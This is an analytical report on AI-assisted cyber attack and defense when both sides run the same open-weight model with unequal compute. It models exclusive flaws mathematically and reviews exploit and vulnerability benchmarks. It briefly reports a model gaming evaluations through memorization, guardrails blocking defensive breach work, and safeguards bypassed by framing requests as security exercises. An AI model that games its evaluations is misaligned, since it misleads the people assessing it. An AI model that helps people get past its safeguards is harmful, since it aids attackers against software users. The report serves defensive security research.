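# Cyber attack and defense between rivals with the same AI model and unequal compute

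## The contest and its terms

An *open-weight model* is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify because its parameters, the numbers set by training, are public. Several such models can now find errors in software and turn them into working attacks. Defenders can use the same skills to find the errors and fix them before attackers exploit them. An attacker and a defender can therefore have the same model, but they will rarely have the same amount of hardware to run it on. A state's hacking unit might have ten or a thousand times the computing power of a hospital, or of the two volunteers who maintain a software library the hospital depends on.

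Both sides in this contest use the same AI model, but they differ in how many times they can run it and how long each run can last. Most arguments about AI and hacking instead compare a better model with a worse one. Keeping the model the same lets us examine how much difference compute alone makes in each task the side with less of it has to do.

### An attack, and the defense against it

An attack begins with a *flaw*, an error in software or configuration that an attacker could use. For example, a program might write past the end of a block of memory, or an administrator might leave a default password in place. The attacker also needs an *exploit*, working code or a sequence of actions that uses the flaw to gain access or control.

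Turning a flaw in a complicated program, such as a web browser, into an exploit takes several steps. Two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), list them in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The attacker first reaches the faulty code and makes the program crash, then gains the ability to read and write its memory at will, then diverts the program from its normal path, and finally runs any code they choose on the victim's machine.

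Most targets worth attacking are networks, so the first machine is only a way in. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, describes the usual sequence. The attacker scouts the target, gains initial access and secures a foothold that will survive a restart. The attacker then steals credentials, gains higher privileges and moves from machine to machine until they control the system that manages logins for everything else.

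An experiment on the Firefox browser shows the early part of this. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, attack each Firefox release while it was current. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes fixes in its code before users receive them. In one attempt the model found an upcoming fix for a memory error, worked out the flaw behind it, and built a way to read and modify memory inside the browser. Firefox's other protections still kept it from the files on the disk, so it added further stages. On the most recent versions, these included a *zero-day*, a flaw that has no fix because the maintainers do not know of it or have not finished repairing it. The result was a web page that copied a file from the computer of anyone who opened it. The method worked on all six versions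 that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26, 2026, for about $1,000 of compute each. The researchers made no progress against Google's Chrome.

An attacker with a working exploit still has more to do. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) notes that in the Firefox case, someone has to put up the malicious page and wait for victims to arrive.

Defense begins when somebody finds the flaw and writes a *patch*, a change to the software that removes it. The maintainers then have to test the patch and put it in a release, which every user has to install. "The defender" is therefore often two parties, the maintainers who write the software and the organizations that run it, and the organizations can do little until the maintainers have finished. The *patch gap* is the time between a fix becoming publicly visible and its installation on users' machines.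 The Firefox attacks took place during this gap. Mozilla had already found and repaired the memory flaws, and the visible repairs revealed them.

Defenders also monitor their systems. Computers and networks keep logs and other signals, together called *telemetry*, and an intruder who steals a password or moves to a new machine usually leaves traces in them. This gives the defender back some chances to stop the attack, since blocking one of its steps may be enough. Mozilla patched the zero-day in the release of October 27, and Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make later patch-gap attacks harder even where memory flaws continue to appear.

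### What the weights give and what compute adds

The download gives both sides the same trained skill on the same terms. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, the owner of a copy can run it privately, adapt it, and rely on it, since no provider can change or withdraw it. These advantages also appeal to attackers. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and ban users, but it permanently loses those options once the weights are public. The model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training. CAISI (2026) concluded that people who host their own copy of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist clever prompting.

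Defenders also benefit from the lack of restrictions. Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach by OpenAI's models because the guardrails on leading US models had blocked the work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

Two sides with identical model weights can still differ in more than compute. The defender knows its own network, holds its own telemetry and may have source code that the attacker has never seen, while the attacker chooses the time and the target. Either side may also have the better *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and working loop. Booz Allen argues that evaluations should measure the model, harness and tools together, and that testing models in isolation understates the risk.

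Compute adds something else, and an attacker can spend it in different ways.

One way to use extra compute is to make more attempts. Results vary a good deal between runs of the same model on the same task. When AISI and CAISI had Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, attack a simulated company network, it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Someone with enough compute for only one attempt would probably have concluded that the model could not do it.

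Compute can also be spent on longer attempts. Their length is usually measured by the *token budget*, the amount of text a model may read and write on a task. A token is a short piece of text, somewhat less than a word in English. A larger budget lets a model diagnose a crash, give up on an approach and try another, as GLM-5.3 did over many hours with Firefox.

The attacker can also go after more targets at once. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects attackers with private copies of the model to manage teams of hacking agents across many victims' networks, checking on them occasionally.

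Extra compute need not bring proportional gains. Further runs of one model may stop turning up new flaws, a point called *saturation*. Because both sides run the same model, they will also find some of the same flaws independently, which is called *rediscovery*. The danger comes from *exclusive flaws*, which the attacker has found and the defender has not. A thousandfold advantage in compute could leave only a handful of these if both sides reach saturation early, but if saturation is far off, the side with more compute will keep finding flaws that the other never finds.

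### The compute ratio in tokens

The *compute ratio*, written r, is the attacker's budget for running the model divided by the defender's:

r = B(attacker) / B(defender)

If both pay the same price per token, r is also the ratio of their tokens. Either side's total then divides up as

total tokens = targets × attempts per target × tokens per attempt

An attacker with r = 1,000 could make a thousand times as many attempts on one victim as an attacker with r = 1. Or it could take on ten times as many victims, try each ten times as often, and let every attempt run ten times as long. If it spreads its compute evenly over a thousand separate organizations, each with as much compute as the first defender, r falls to 1 against each of them, except when they all run the same software and one exploit works on all of them.

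GLM-5.3 is an example of how much hardware a model can need. Z.ai's download page, *GLM-5.3* (2026), lists its size as 753 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the more compact of its main formats, the model takes up about 753 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200, a data-center processor, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes. That is enough to hold the model and leave about 375 gigabytes for the text it is working on. At two bytes per parameter, the model would need two such servers. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, only 40 billion of the parameters are active for any one token. This makes the model fast for its size, but all 753 billion parameters still have to be in memory.

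The same article gives a speed of 90 tokens per second, or about 7.8 million tokens a day for a single agent. Suppose one server can run 20 agents at that speed. A well-tuned server might run more, but an error in this assumption would change both sides' agent counts by the same proportion.

| Compute ratio | Attacker's servers | Agents at work at once | Tokens written per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
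| 1 | 1 | 20 | 156 million |
| 10 | 10 | 200 | 1.6 billion |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 156 billion |

The bottom row represents 8,000 processors. A state or a large company could assemble that many, but most criminal gangs could not unless they stole access to someone else's. Many defenders cannot buy even one such server, but they can rent the model by the token, so r compares budgets rather than numbers of machines. At Z.ai's launch price of $4.40 per million tokens written, $1,000 buys about 227 million tokens. Much of the bill is for reading, because an agent keeps rereading its earlier work, but rereading costs only 26 cents per million tokens.

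### How good the shared model is

The contest matters in practice only if the models that anyone can download are strong enough to be useful in it. Evidence from 2026 indicates that they are some months behind the best closed models, which are available only through their developers' services.

AISI's July study estimated how far open models lag behind closed models that perform about as well. On 70 short tasks, covering skills such as web exploitation and cryptography, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On *cyber ranges*, simulated networks built to test attacks from first access to full control, it matched the older Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. Including DeepSeek's V4-Pro, AISI estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. AISI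 treats the cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and thinks its set-up slightly underestimates what open models can do. CAISI, using its own tests, also rated GLM-5.2's cyber ability as level with that of Opus 4.6.

A lag measured in months can hide a large difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded, and AISI warned that its figure did not predict whether open models would follow. Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July, did not catch up. AISI and CAISI tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack across about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. It also did not reach the highest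 level of exploit writing on any task. But it completed the simulated attack once, which led the two institutes to conclude that it could attack a small, weakly defended company network unaided if someone first gave it access. The simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. Axios reported that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights for two weeks of safety work and meanwhile let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. According to Baptista and Chen, the company also added screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work and training to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring depend on control of the servers, so they do not apply to downloaded copies. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were out. The download page has since shown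 410,074 downloads in a single month.

Training models to refuse has not worked well either. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting such models, but the Firefox researchers had a similar experience. They called their task a security exercise and met no refusals.

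GLM-5.3's distance from the frontier is less settled. Fasano and colleagues say that it can build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview can, and Lambert agrees, though he is much less alarmed about open models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry ranks it first among open-weight models on a combined index from the research organization Epoch AI, but level with the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview. The security company Irregular also found a sizable lag. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multistage attack scenarios. That was the company's best result for an open-weight model, but closed models had started on the same progression in December 2025 with GPT-5.2.

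Irregular also found that memorization may have inflated some of the scores. It planted flaws in well-known open-source code, and in about 80% of the successful runs examined, GLM-5.3 relied partly on its memory of the original code. Remembering the correct version makes the task easier than it would be with new code.

The gap seems to have been about half a year when GLM-5.3 was released. That is longer than the four-month average Epoch AI has measured for general ability since January 2026, but still short enough to make the shared model a serious tool for both attack and repair.

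### Where the premise gives out

A rival that can afford a thousand times the defender's compute may also have a better model than the public one. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described its hardest range so far, a network with stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way through. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model that beats GLM-5.3 at writing exploits in Z.ai's own tests, never solved it. If the attacker had one of the newer models, r would understate the defender's disadvantage, because a thousand more runs of a weaker model may never achieve what one run of a stronger model does. However, AISI tested these models with their safeguards off, so an outsider would have to steal such a model, build its equal or defeat the protections on the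 public version. Defenders can also get a better model first, as when Anthropic gave trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview months before a comparable open model existed.

The attacker might also retrain the shared model. In August 2025, OpenAI tried this on its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, training it on capture-the-flag challenges (practice puzzles in hacking) to make it as dangerous as possible. According to OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, the retrained version still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. GLM-5.3, however, has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every gain to further training, including exploit-writing scores more than twice as high. Japan's AI Safety Institute also measured more than a doubling, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai had an experienced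 laboratory and a large supply of training tasks, which most attackers lack. A state could acquire both, and could then use part of its thousandfold compute advantage to improve its copy before running it.

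## Estimating what a compute advantage buys

People disagree about how many exclusive flaws an attacker would gain by running the shared model a thousand times as much as the defender can. Two short essays from April 2026 point to opposite answers.

### More tokens or a better model

In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Drew Breunig argues that security is becoming a spending contest. To make a system safe, a defender has to spend more tokens finding exploits than attackers will spend using them. Breunig compares this to cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin, where computers race to solve a guessing puzzle and the odds of winning depend on how many guesses each one makes. As evidence, Breunig cites AISI's tests on the simulated attack "The Last Ones", which found models still making progress at the largest budget tried, 100 million tokens per attempt. If that holds for real software,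 developers will write code, review it, and then pay a model to attack it until their budget runs out. How much they need to spend will depend on what an exploit is worth to an attacker.

On this view, a defender facing r = 10 loses unless it can find allies. Breunig points out that companies relying on the same open-source library can all pay to search it. If twenty companies with equal budgets shared their findings and didn't duplicate work, they would reduce r from 10 to 0.5 on that library. But a widely used library is also a more valuable target, so attackers have reason to spend more on it too.

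The evidence is not strong enough to support the argument. "The Last Ones" measures how far a model gets through one fixed attack, not how many new flaws it can find in a program. Breunig's price of $12,500 per attempt is also probably too high. It assumes a flat rate of $125 per million tokens, but most of an agent's tokens come from rereading, which is cheap. At GLM-5.3's launch prices, 100 million tokens would cost $26 if all of them were rereading and $440 if the model wrote every one.

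Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, replied that proof of work is the wrong analogy. Proof of work is a guessing puzzle, and enough guesses are certain to solve it. Repeated runs of a language model on the same code take different paths, but the code has a limited number of states, and the model has a limited number of meaningful ways to explore them. He argued that more runs eventually add nothing, and the model's intelligence becomes the limit.

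The example is a flaw in how the OpenBSD operating system handles selective acknowledgments, part of the protocol that carries most internet traffic. Finding it requires combining three facts: the code doesn't check the start of a range, a number can overflow, and the program can then enter a branch where a pointer is empty but never should be. Sanfilippo tested weaker models, and suggests that doubters try the 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss. Weak models sometimes report the missing check or the overflow, but without identifying why the combination is dangerous. Somewhat stronger models report fewer false problems, so they are less likely to report anything at all. Running either kind of model for longer does not help it find the flaw.

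This evidence comes from one person's trials on one flaw, though older tools show a similar pattern. *SyzRetrospector* (2024) reports that Syzbot, Google's automated tester for the Linux kernel, was running out of old bugs to find, while new error detectors led to a jump in the bugs it could reveal.

If Sanfilippo is right, rivals with equal models tend toward parity. Neither side can find flaws beyond the model's ability, and a defender who can run the model enough times will find everything the attacker can. That may still take a lot of compute. If one server can do this in a day, the attacker's other 999 servers add no advantage. If it takes 500 servers a month, only the attacker can do it.

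Some of the disagreement is about what counts as diminishing returns. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, success rates rose by about the same amount each time the token budget per attempt doubled. The success rate keeps rising, as Breunig says, but going from 16 million tokens to 32 million raises it only about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million. The cost per success fell at first and then rose again, as one would expect if the extra tokens increasingly go to runs that have already gone wrong.

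Extra compute also helps more with some tasks than with others. According to Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, tokens can be turned into results only if the model can search without human help and a fast, accurate check can confirm when it has succeeded. Inside a victim's network, one wrong move can alert the defender and end the whole operation, so an attacker cannot retry freely as it can when searching its own copy of the code. The calculations below therefore apply only to the search for flaws.

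### When both budgets grow

An older argument concerns what happens if everyone gets more compute and the ratio stays the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, imagine a program with a fixed number of flaws, K. The attacker puts in effort A and the defender effort D, measured so that one unit finds one flaw on average. The attacker then ends up with

zero-days = min(K, A) × (K − min(K, D)) / K

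The attacker's zero-days equal the number of flaws it finds multiplied by the share the defender has missed. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and both sides spend equal effort searching for them. The attacker gets 9 zero-days when each side spends 10 units of effort, 25 at 50 units, 9 again at 90, and none at 100. When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaw. Once the defender has found nearly everything, there is little left for the attacker to find alone. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and compare it to building a wall along a border. A wall along half the border gives much less than half the protection, because an invader can go around it.

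With unequal budgets, the same formula gives a much worse early phase for the defender. At r = 10, the attacker's stock of exclusive flaws peaks at 90, when the defender has put in only 10 units and the attacker has already found all 100 flaws. More compute can't add to the stock after that, and it shrinks by one with each further flaw the defender finds. The defender still reaches safety at 100 units, but it is in more danger until then.

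The formula leaves out any tendency for the two sides to find the same flaws. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, including this tendency helps the defender, but the curve still rises and then falls. They also cite the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who argued that attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaws as defenders, so defensive searching barely reduces the attacker's stock of flaws. That fits the early part of their curve, where both sides have found only a small fraction of the flaws.

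In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Withers (2025) doubts that defenders will get much further along it. Older automated tools cost so little to run that a defender could use them on everything. The strongest AI costs a significant amount for each piece of code it examines, so the defender's bill grows with the amount of software it has to protect, while an attacker can concentrate on one part. If a defender splits its budget evenly across 50 equally important programs, an attacker with the same total budget can outspend it 50 to 1 on any one of them. If the attacker's total budget is 10 times larger (r = 10), that ratio rises to 500 to 1.

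Withers also regards the flaws in complex software as "effectively inexhaustible" under present development methods, so stronger tools should keep finding more. But Withers treats this as a risk, and thinks AI tends to help defenders for now. The strength of the cost argument depends on how much extra spending improves results, and the price of a given level of ability has been falling at least tenfold a year.

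Attackers do not always concentrate their compute on one target, either. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) expect profit-seeking criminals to probe thousands of targets and accept failure at most of them. Spreading compute out lowers the ratio at each target, so from here on r means the ratio of the two sides' compute budgets for the same piece of software.

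### Counting the flaws that only the attacker finds

This calculation uses illustrative numbers, chosen to show how the outcomes differ. Let N(b) be the number of flaws that a search with budget b finds on average. The defender's budget is B and the attacker's is rB.

If both sides run the same model in the same way, and the runs are independent, it makes no difference who pays for a run. The two searches together find as many flaws as a single search with the combined budget, (1 + r)B. The defender finds N(B) of them. Only the attacker has found the rest:

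exclusive flaws = N((1 + r)B) − N(B)

Everything now depends on how N grows.

Suppose first that it saturates. Let the program contain K flaws that the model is able to find, and let h be the budget that finds half of them, so that N(b) = K(1 − 2^(−b/h)). The attacker's exclusive flaws are then

K × (2^(−B/h) − 2^(−(1 + r)B/h))

This is at most K × 2^(−B/h), the number the defender has yet to find, so it shrinks toward zero as B grows, however large r is.

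With logarithmic growth, each doubling of the budget adds the same number of flaws. N(b) is a·ln(b) plus a constant, and the difference is a·ln(1 + r). This difference does not depend on the defender's budget, so raising both budgets by the same factor leaves the attacker's exclusive stock unchanged. A larger ratio helps the attacker, but slowly. Raising r from 10 to 1,000 multiplies the stock by about 2.9.

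*Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) found this pattern in fuzzers, simple programs that feed software huge numbers of altered inputs to make it crash. In the paper's worked example, Google stops finding bugs with 25,000 machines, so it switches to 2.5 million and finds five new critical bugs. After Google fixes those, an attacker with 250 million machines finds at most five more. The formula gives nearly the same answer. Five bugs per hundredfold increase means a = 5/ln(100), or about 1.09, and 1.09 × ln(101) is about 5.0.

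The worst case for the defender is a power law, N(b) = c·b^β, with β between 0 and 1. The attacker's exclusive flaws come to

c × B^β × ((1 + r)^β − 1)

and they increase as both budgets grow. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, describe flaw discovery this way. In their version the rate of discovery falls as n^(−α), where n counts the attempts so far. If α is above 1, the search saturates. If it is below 1, the search keeps finding flaws, and β = 1 − α. They put α at 2 to 4 for simple fuzzers and about 0.4 for the human researchers in a bug bounty program, which pays people to report flaws. The human figure gives β = 0.6. No real program has infinitely many flaws, so the curve has to bend eventually, but Lohn and Jackson think that could take many years.

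In the table, all three curves start with a defender who finds 50 flaws. The saturating curve assumes 100 findable flaws in total, the logarithmic curve adds 10 flaws for each doubling of the budget, and the power law uses β = 0.6. When the defender's budget rises tenfold, so does the attacker's.

| Growth of N | Defender's budget | Exclusive flaws, r = 1 | r = 10 | r = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
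| Saturating | Starting level | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Saturating | Ten times that | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Logarithmic | Starting level | 10 | 35 | 100 |
| Logarithmic | Ten times that | 10 | 35 | 100 |
| Power law | Starting level | 26 | 161 | 3,107 |
| Power law | Ten times that | 103 | 640 | 12,368 |

At r = 1,000 and the higher budget, the attacker has either almost no exclusive flaws or more than twelve thousand, depending on the curve. A defender therefore learns very little from the ratio without also knowing the curve.

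The shape of the curve depends on how many hard flaws there are for each easy one. If about as many flaws take 100 to 1,000 runs to find as take 10 to 100, the number found grows logarithmically with the number of runs. If each harder tenfold range contains more flaws than the one before, growth follows a power law. If the search finds no flaws in the harder ranges, the total levels off. This can happen because the code has no more flaws or because the model cannot recognize those that remain, which is Sanfilippo's case. In the second case, a stronger model could find more.

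It is unclear which of these curves language models will follow. Unlike fuzzers, they can work out what code does, which should help them find hard flaws. But a thousand copies of one model may vary less than the many people in a bug bounty program, who have different habits and training.

Mozilla expects the search for vulnerabilities in Firefox to reach saturation. Its post *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called the defects "finite" and said that defenders could at last find them all. Even if the defects are finite, the defender needs enough compute to finish the search. Firefox had not reached that point by the autumn, when GLM-5.3's attack on the browser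 included a zero-day.

### The odds for a single flaw

The same reasoning works for one flaw. Let p be the chance that the defender finds it with budget B. The attacker has r times as many runs, so its chance of missing the flaw is (1 − p)^r. The chance that only the attacker finds it is

(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − p)^r)

Very easy flaws pose little danger because the defender usually finds them too. If p is 95%, the attacker's chance of being the only one to find the flaw is at most 5%, even with unlimited compute. Both sides usually miss extremely hard flaws. If p is 0.01%, the attacker alone finds the flaw about 0.1% of the time at r = 10, though this rises to 9.5% at r = 1,000. The most dangerous flaws are between these extremes, hard enough that the defender will probably miss them but easy enough that the attacker will probably find them. The worst value of p for each ratio can be found by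 setting the derivative, with respect to p, of the attacker's chance of being the only finder to zero.

| Compute ratio | Defender finds the worst-case flaw | Attacker finds it | Only the attacker finds it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 21% | 91% | 72% |
| 100 | 5% | 99% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 99.9% | 99% |

These are upper limits for a single flaw. A program with mostly easy flaws would have far fewer exclusive ones than one might infer from the last column.

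If both sides keep searching until they find the flaw, the outcome depends on who finds it first. If they start together and every run has the same chance of success, the attacker finds it first with probability r/(1 + r), where r is the attacker's budget divided by the defender's. That probability is 50% for equal budgets, 91% at r = 10 and 99.9% at r = 1,000.

The length of the attacker's lead depends mostly on how quickly the defender finds the flaw. Suppose the defender would need 30 days on average to find a particular flaw. The attacker is then the only one who knows about it for an average of 30 × r/(1 + r) days, counting cases where the defender finds it first as zero. This is 15 days at r = 1, 27 at r = 10 and just under 30 at r = 1,000. Increasing the attacker's compute a hundredfold, from r = 10 to r = 1,000, adds less than three days. If the defender instead doubles its own compute,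 starting from r = 10, the average falls from 27 days to 12.5.

A head start helps more. Developers can search their code before they release it, and a trusted defender may get a better model early, as Mozilla did with Mythos Preview. If the defender has a chance q of finding the flaw during that time, the attacker's chance of being first falls to

(1 − q) × r/(1 + r)

When q is 90%, the attacker's figure falls from 91% to 9% at r = 10, and from 99.9% to 10% at r = 1,000. No amount of compute can raise it above 1 − q.

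But the defender has only its own limited hardware to search with during the head start. Thirty days of searching gives it a 63% chance of finding a flaw that takes 30 days to find on average, and only an 8% chance if the average is a year. Lohn and Jackson conclude that, for cleaning up code before release, a tool that finds flaws quickly but soon stops finding new ones is better than a more creative one that keeps finding them for years, because the aim is to leave little for attackers to find.

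### What would test the assumptions

The shape of N is the easiest thing to get wrong. Measuring it means running one model on the same code at compute budgets that differ by a factor of a thousand or more, and counting the distinct, confirmed flaws found at each level. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) found, in several years of data from Google's continuous fuzzing service, that bugs often come in bursts with quiet periods between them. A defender who stopped at the first plateau could therefore wrongly conclude that more compute would find nothing new.

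The formula also assumes that both sides' runs are interchangeable and independent. It already accounts for both sides finding the easy flaws. Two teams could test the formula by each searching the same code with budget B. Their lists should have 2N(B) − N(2B) flaws in common. A larger overlap would mean fewer exclusive flaws than the formula predicts, and a smaller one, perhaps because the teams use different harnesses, would mean more.

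Coordination could also break the assumption, because an attacker's agents can share what they learn instead of each starting from nothing. *UltraFuzz* (2020) found that well-coordinated fuzzers could speed up more than in proportion to the number of machines, which challenges the law Böhme and Falk proposed. Comparing a hundred cooperating agents with a hundred isolated ones would show whether language models gain as much from coordination.

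In the calculation, either side can divide its budget however it likes, but a real run may need to reach a certain length before it can succeed. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after AISI raised the token limit from 10 million to 50 million. A defender who splits its budget into short runs could miss every flaw that takes a long run to find. But every AISI run at the higher limit cost less than $60, so even a small defender can afford some long runs on tasks like these. Success rates at different run lengths would show how to divide the budget.

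Another assumption is that a flaw is gone once the defender finds it. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that the technology favors defenders, but only if they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Suppose the defender finds 50 flaws but has installed repairs for only 20. The other 30 are still open to any attacker who finds them, and publishing a repair can help an attacker find the flaw it fixes. Repair success rates and the patch gap measure how far N(B) overstates the defender's progress.

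The formula also treats every flaw the attacker finds as exploitable. Many are not, because the attacker cannot reach the faulty code or other protections contain the damage. The correction for this is the share of flaws that the model can turn into working exploits at a given budget.

Finally, N describes a program that doesn't change, but real software is updated, and each update can introduce flaws that neither side has searched for. Suppose one new flaw arrives each week and the defender takes four weeks on average to find each one. At any moment, the attacker then knows of about 2 flaws that the defender hasn't found at r = 1, 3.6 at r = 10 and 4 at r = 1,000. The defender can reduce that number by searching faster or introducing fewer flaws, and can tell whether it is keeping up from the age of the flaws it finds.

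## Finding flaws before the attacker does

A model-driven search for flaws has five steps: choose where to look, run many attempts, confirm the reported flaws, merge duplicates, and decide when to stop. Most of the compute goes to running the attempts, but the other steps also affect how many real flaws the search finds.

### From a target to a confirmed flaw

The choice of target matters because some code has had far more scrutiny than the rest. *Fuzzing at Scale* (2024) reports 4,908 bugs in 675 Ubuntu programs after three days of fuzzing.

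The researchers left out programs that Google already fuzzes continuously, because a few more days of fuzzing were unlikely to find anything new.

Software can also narrow the search within a program. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) turned 2,710 published repairs into 1,033 rules about risky code. One rule covers outside input that reaches a system command without proper quoting. An ordinary parser lists every place where a rule might apply, and simple filters discard those that are clearly safe. On 15 targets, the filters cut about 745,000 places to 293,000. A small, cheap model then examines the rest, a few at a time.

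A single run rarely finds every flaw that a model can find. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) found that an average run recovered about 68% to 91% of the confirmed flaws that two runs of the same model found between them. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave consistent results over three identical scans.

More attempts also bring more false alarms. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated model scans of JavaScript code with the results of Snyk's own conventional scanner. Of the 158 Claude findings that the scanner had also reported, 134 appeared in all five runs. But of the 161 model findings that the scanner had not reported, 80 appeared in only one run. Some of those 80 could be real flaws that the model rarely finds and others could be mistakes, so the defender needs a test to separate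 them.

The usual test for a memory error is an input that crashes the program. When Wu and colleagues scanned 14 programs, the model produced 2,933 findings, and their system obtained evidence for 644 of them by running code. A failed test doesn't prove a finding is false, because the system may have been unable to set up the right conditions.

Duplicate reports can be hard to spot because one flaw can crash a program in several ways. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 48 crash reports for ten known flaws. Sorting the reports by the functions running at the time of the crash gave 20 groups rather than ten. The researchers instead count two reports as duplicates if one minimal repair would fix both crashes.

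When to stop fuzzing depends on cost. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* compares the cost of running a fuzzer and handling the bugs it finds with the cost of responding to vulnerabilities it would have prevented. The useful figure is the cost of finding the next flaw, which can be much higher than the average so far.

### The curve for fuzzers

The early measurements of how flaw discovery grows with compute came from fuzzing. Böhme and Falk ran two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They simulated extra machines by counting an hour on one machine as half an hour on two. Each doubling of the machines added about as many new flaws as the previous one, or fewer.

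In one set of programs, 512 machines would take less than a minute to find the same flaws that one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. An attacker with r = 512 could therefore find every flaw on the defender's list almost at once, but would find new ones only slowly.

Böhme and Falk explain this with a simple model. Let pᵢ be the chance that one random input triggers flaw i. After n inputs, the expected number of flaws found is

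S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

The flaws most likely to appear in any one input turn up early. Those that remain are less and less likely to appear, so each takes longer to find.

Some programs did not follow a smooth curve. On the network analyzer Wireshark, 64 machines reached no more code than 8. On the software library libxml2, progress unexpectedly sped up after a slow stretch, and a three-month run showed two phases with different slopes.

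### Seven models on the Windows kernel

Kim and colleagues measured the curve for language models on 12 components of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Each agent received one compiled component without source code. It had a disassembler for reading compiled code, a debugger, and two virtual machines with no internet access. The researchers prompted each agent to find every distinct crash, with no hint about where to look.

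For each flaw, the agent had to supply a program that crashed Windows and an explanation of the cause. An automated judge ran the program on four fresh pairs of virtual machines, and GPT-6 Sol compared the explanation with the crash in a single query. Repeating the test was worthwhile because 62 of the 248 flaws that passed did not cause a crash every time.

Each agent spent about a day on each component, stopping once it had written 3 million tokens, including its reasoning. The total of 248 flaws counts each flaw once for every model that found it.

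| Model | Weights | Flaws by 2 million tokens per component | Flaws by 3 million | Total cost | Cost per flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | Closed | 73 | 116 | $4,318 | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 42 | 56 | $9,788 | $175 |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 24 | 25 | $4,120 | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 17 | 19 | $208 | $11 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 7 | 15 | $2,478 | $165 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 8 | 13 | $5,020 | $386 |
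| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | 4 | 4 | $92 | $23 |

An OpenAI grant supported the work, and GPT-6 Sol judged its own reports as well as all the others. But human reviewers overturned only one of its 277 acceptances in this experiment.

GPT-6 Sol had found 51 flaws by the first million tokens per component. Going from 51 to 116 on three times the budget implies a power law with an exponent of

β = ln(116/51) / ln(3) ≈ 0.75

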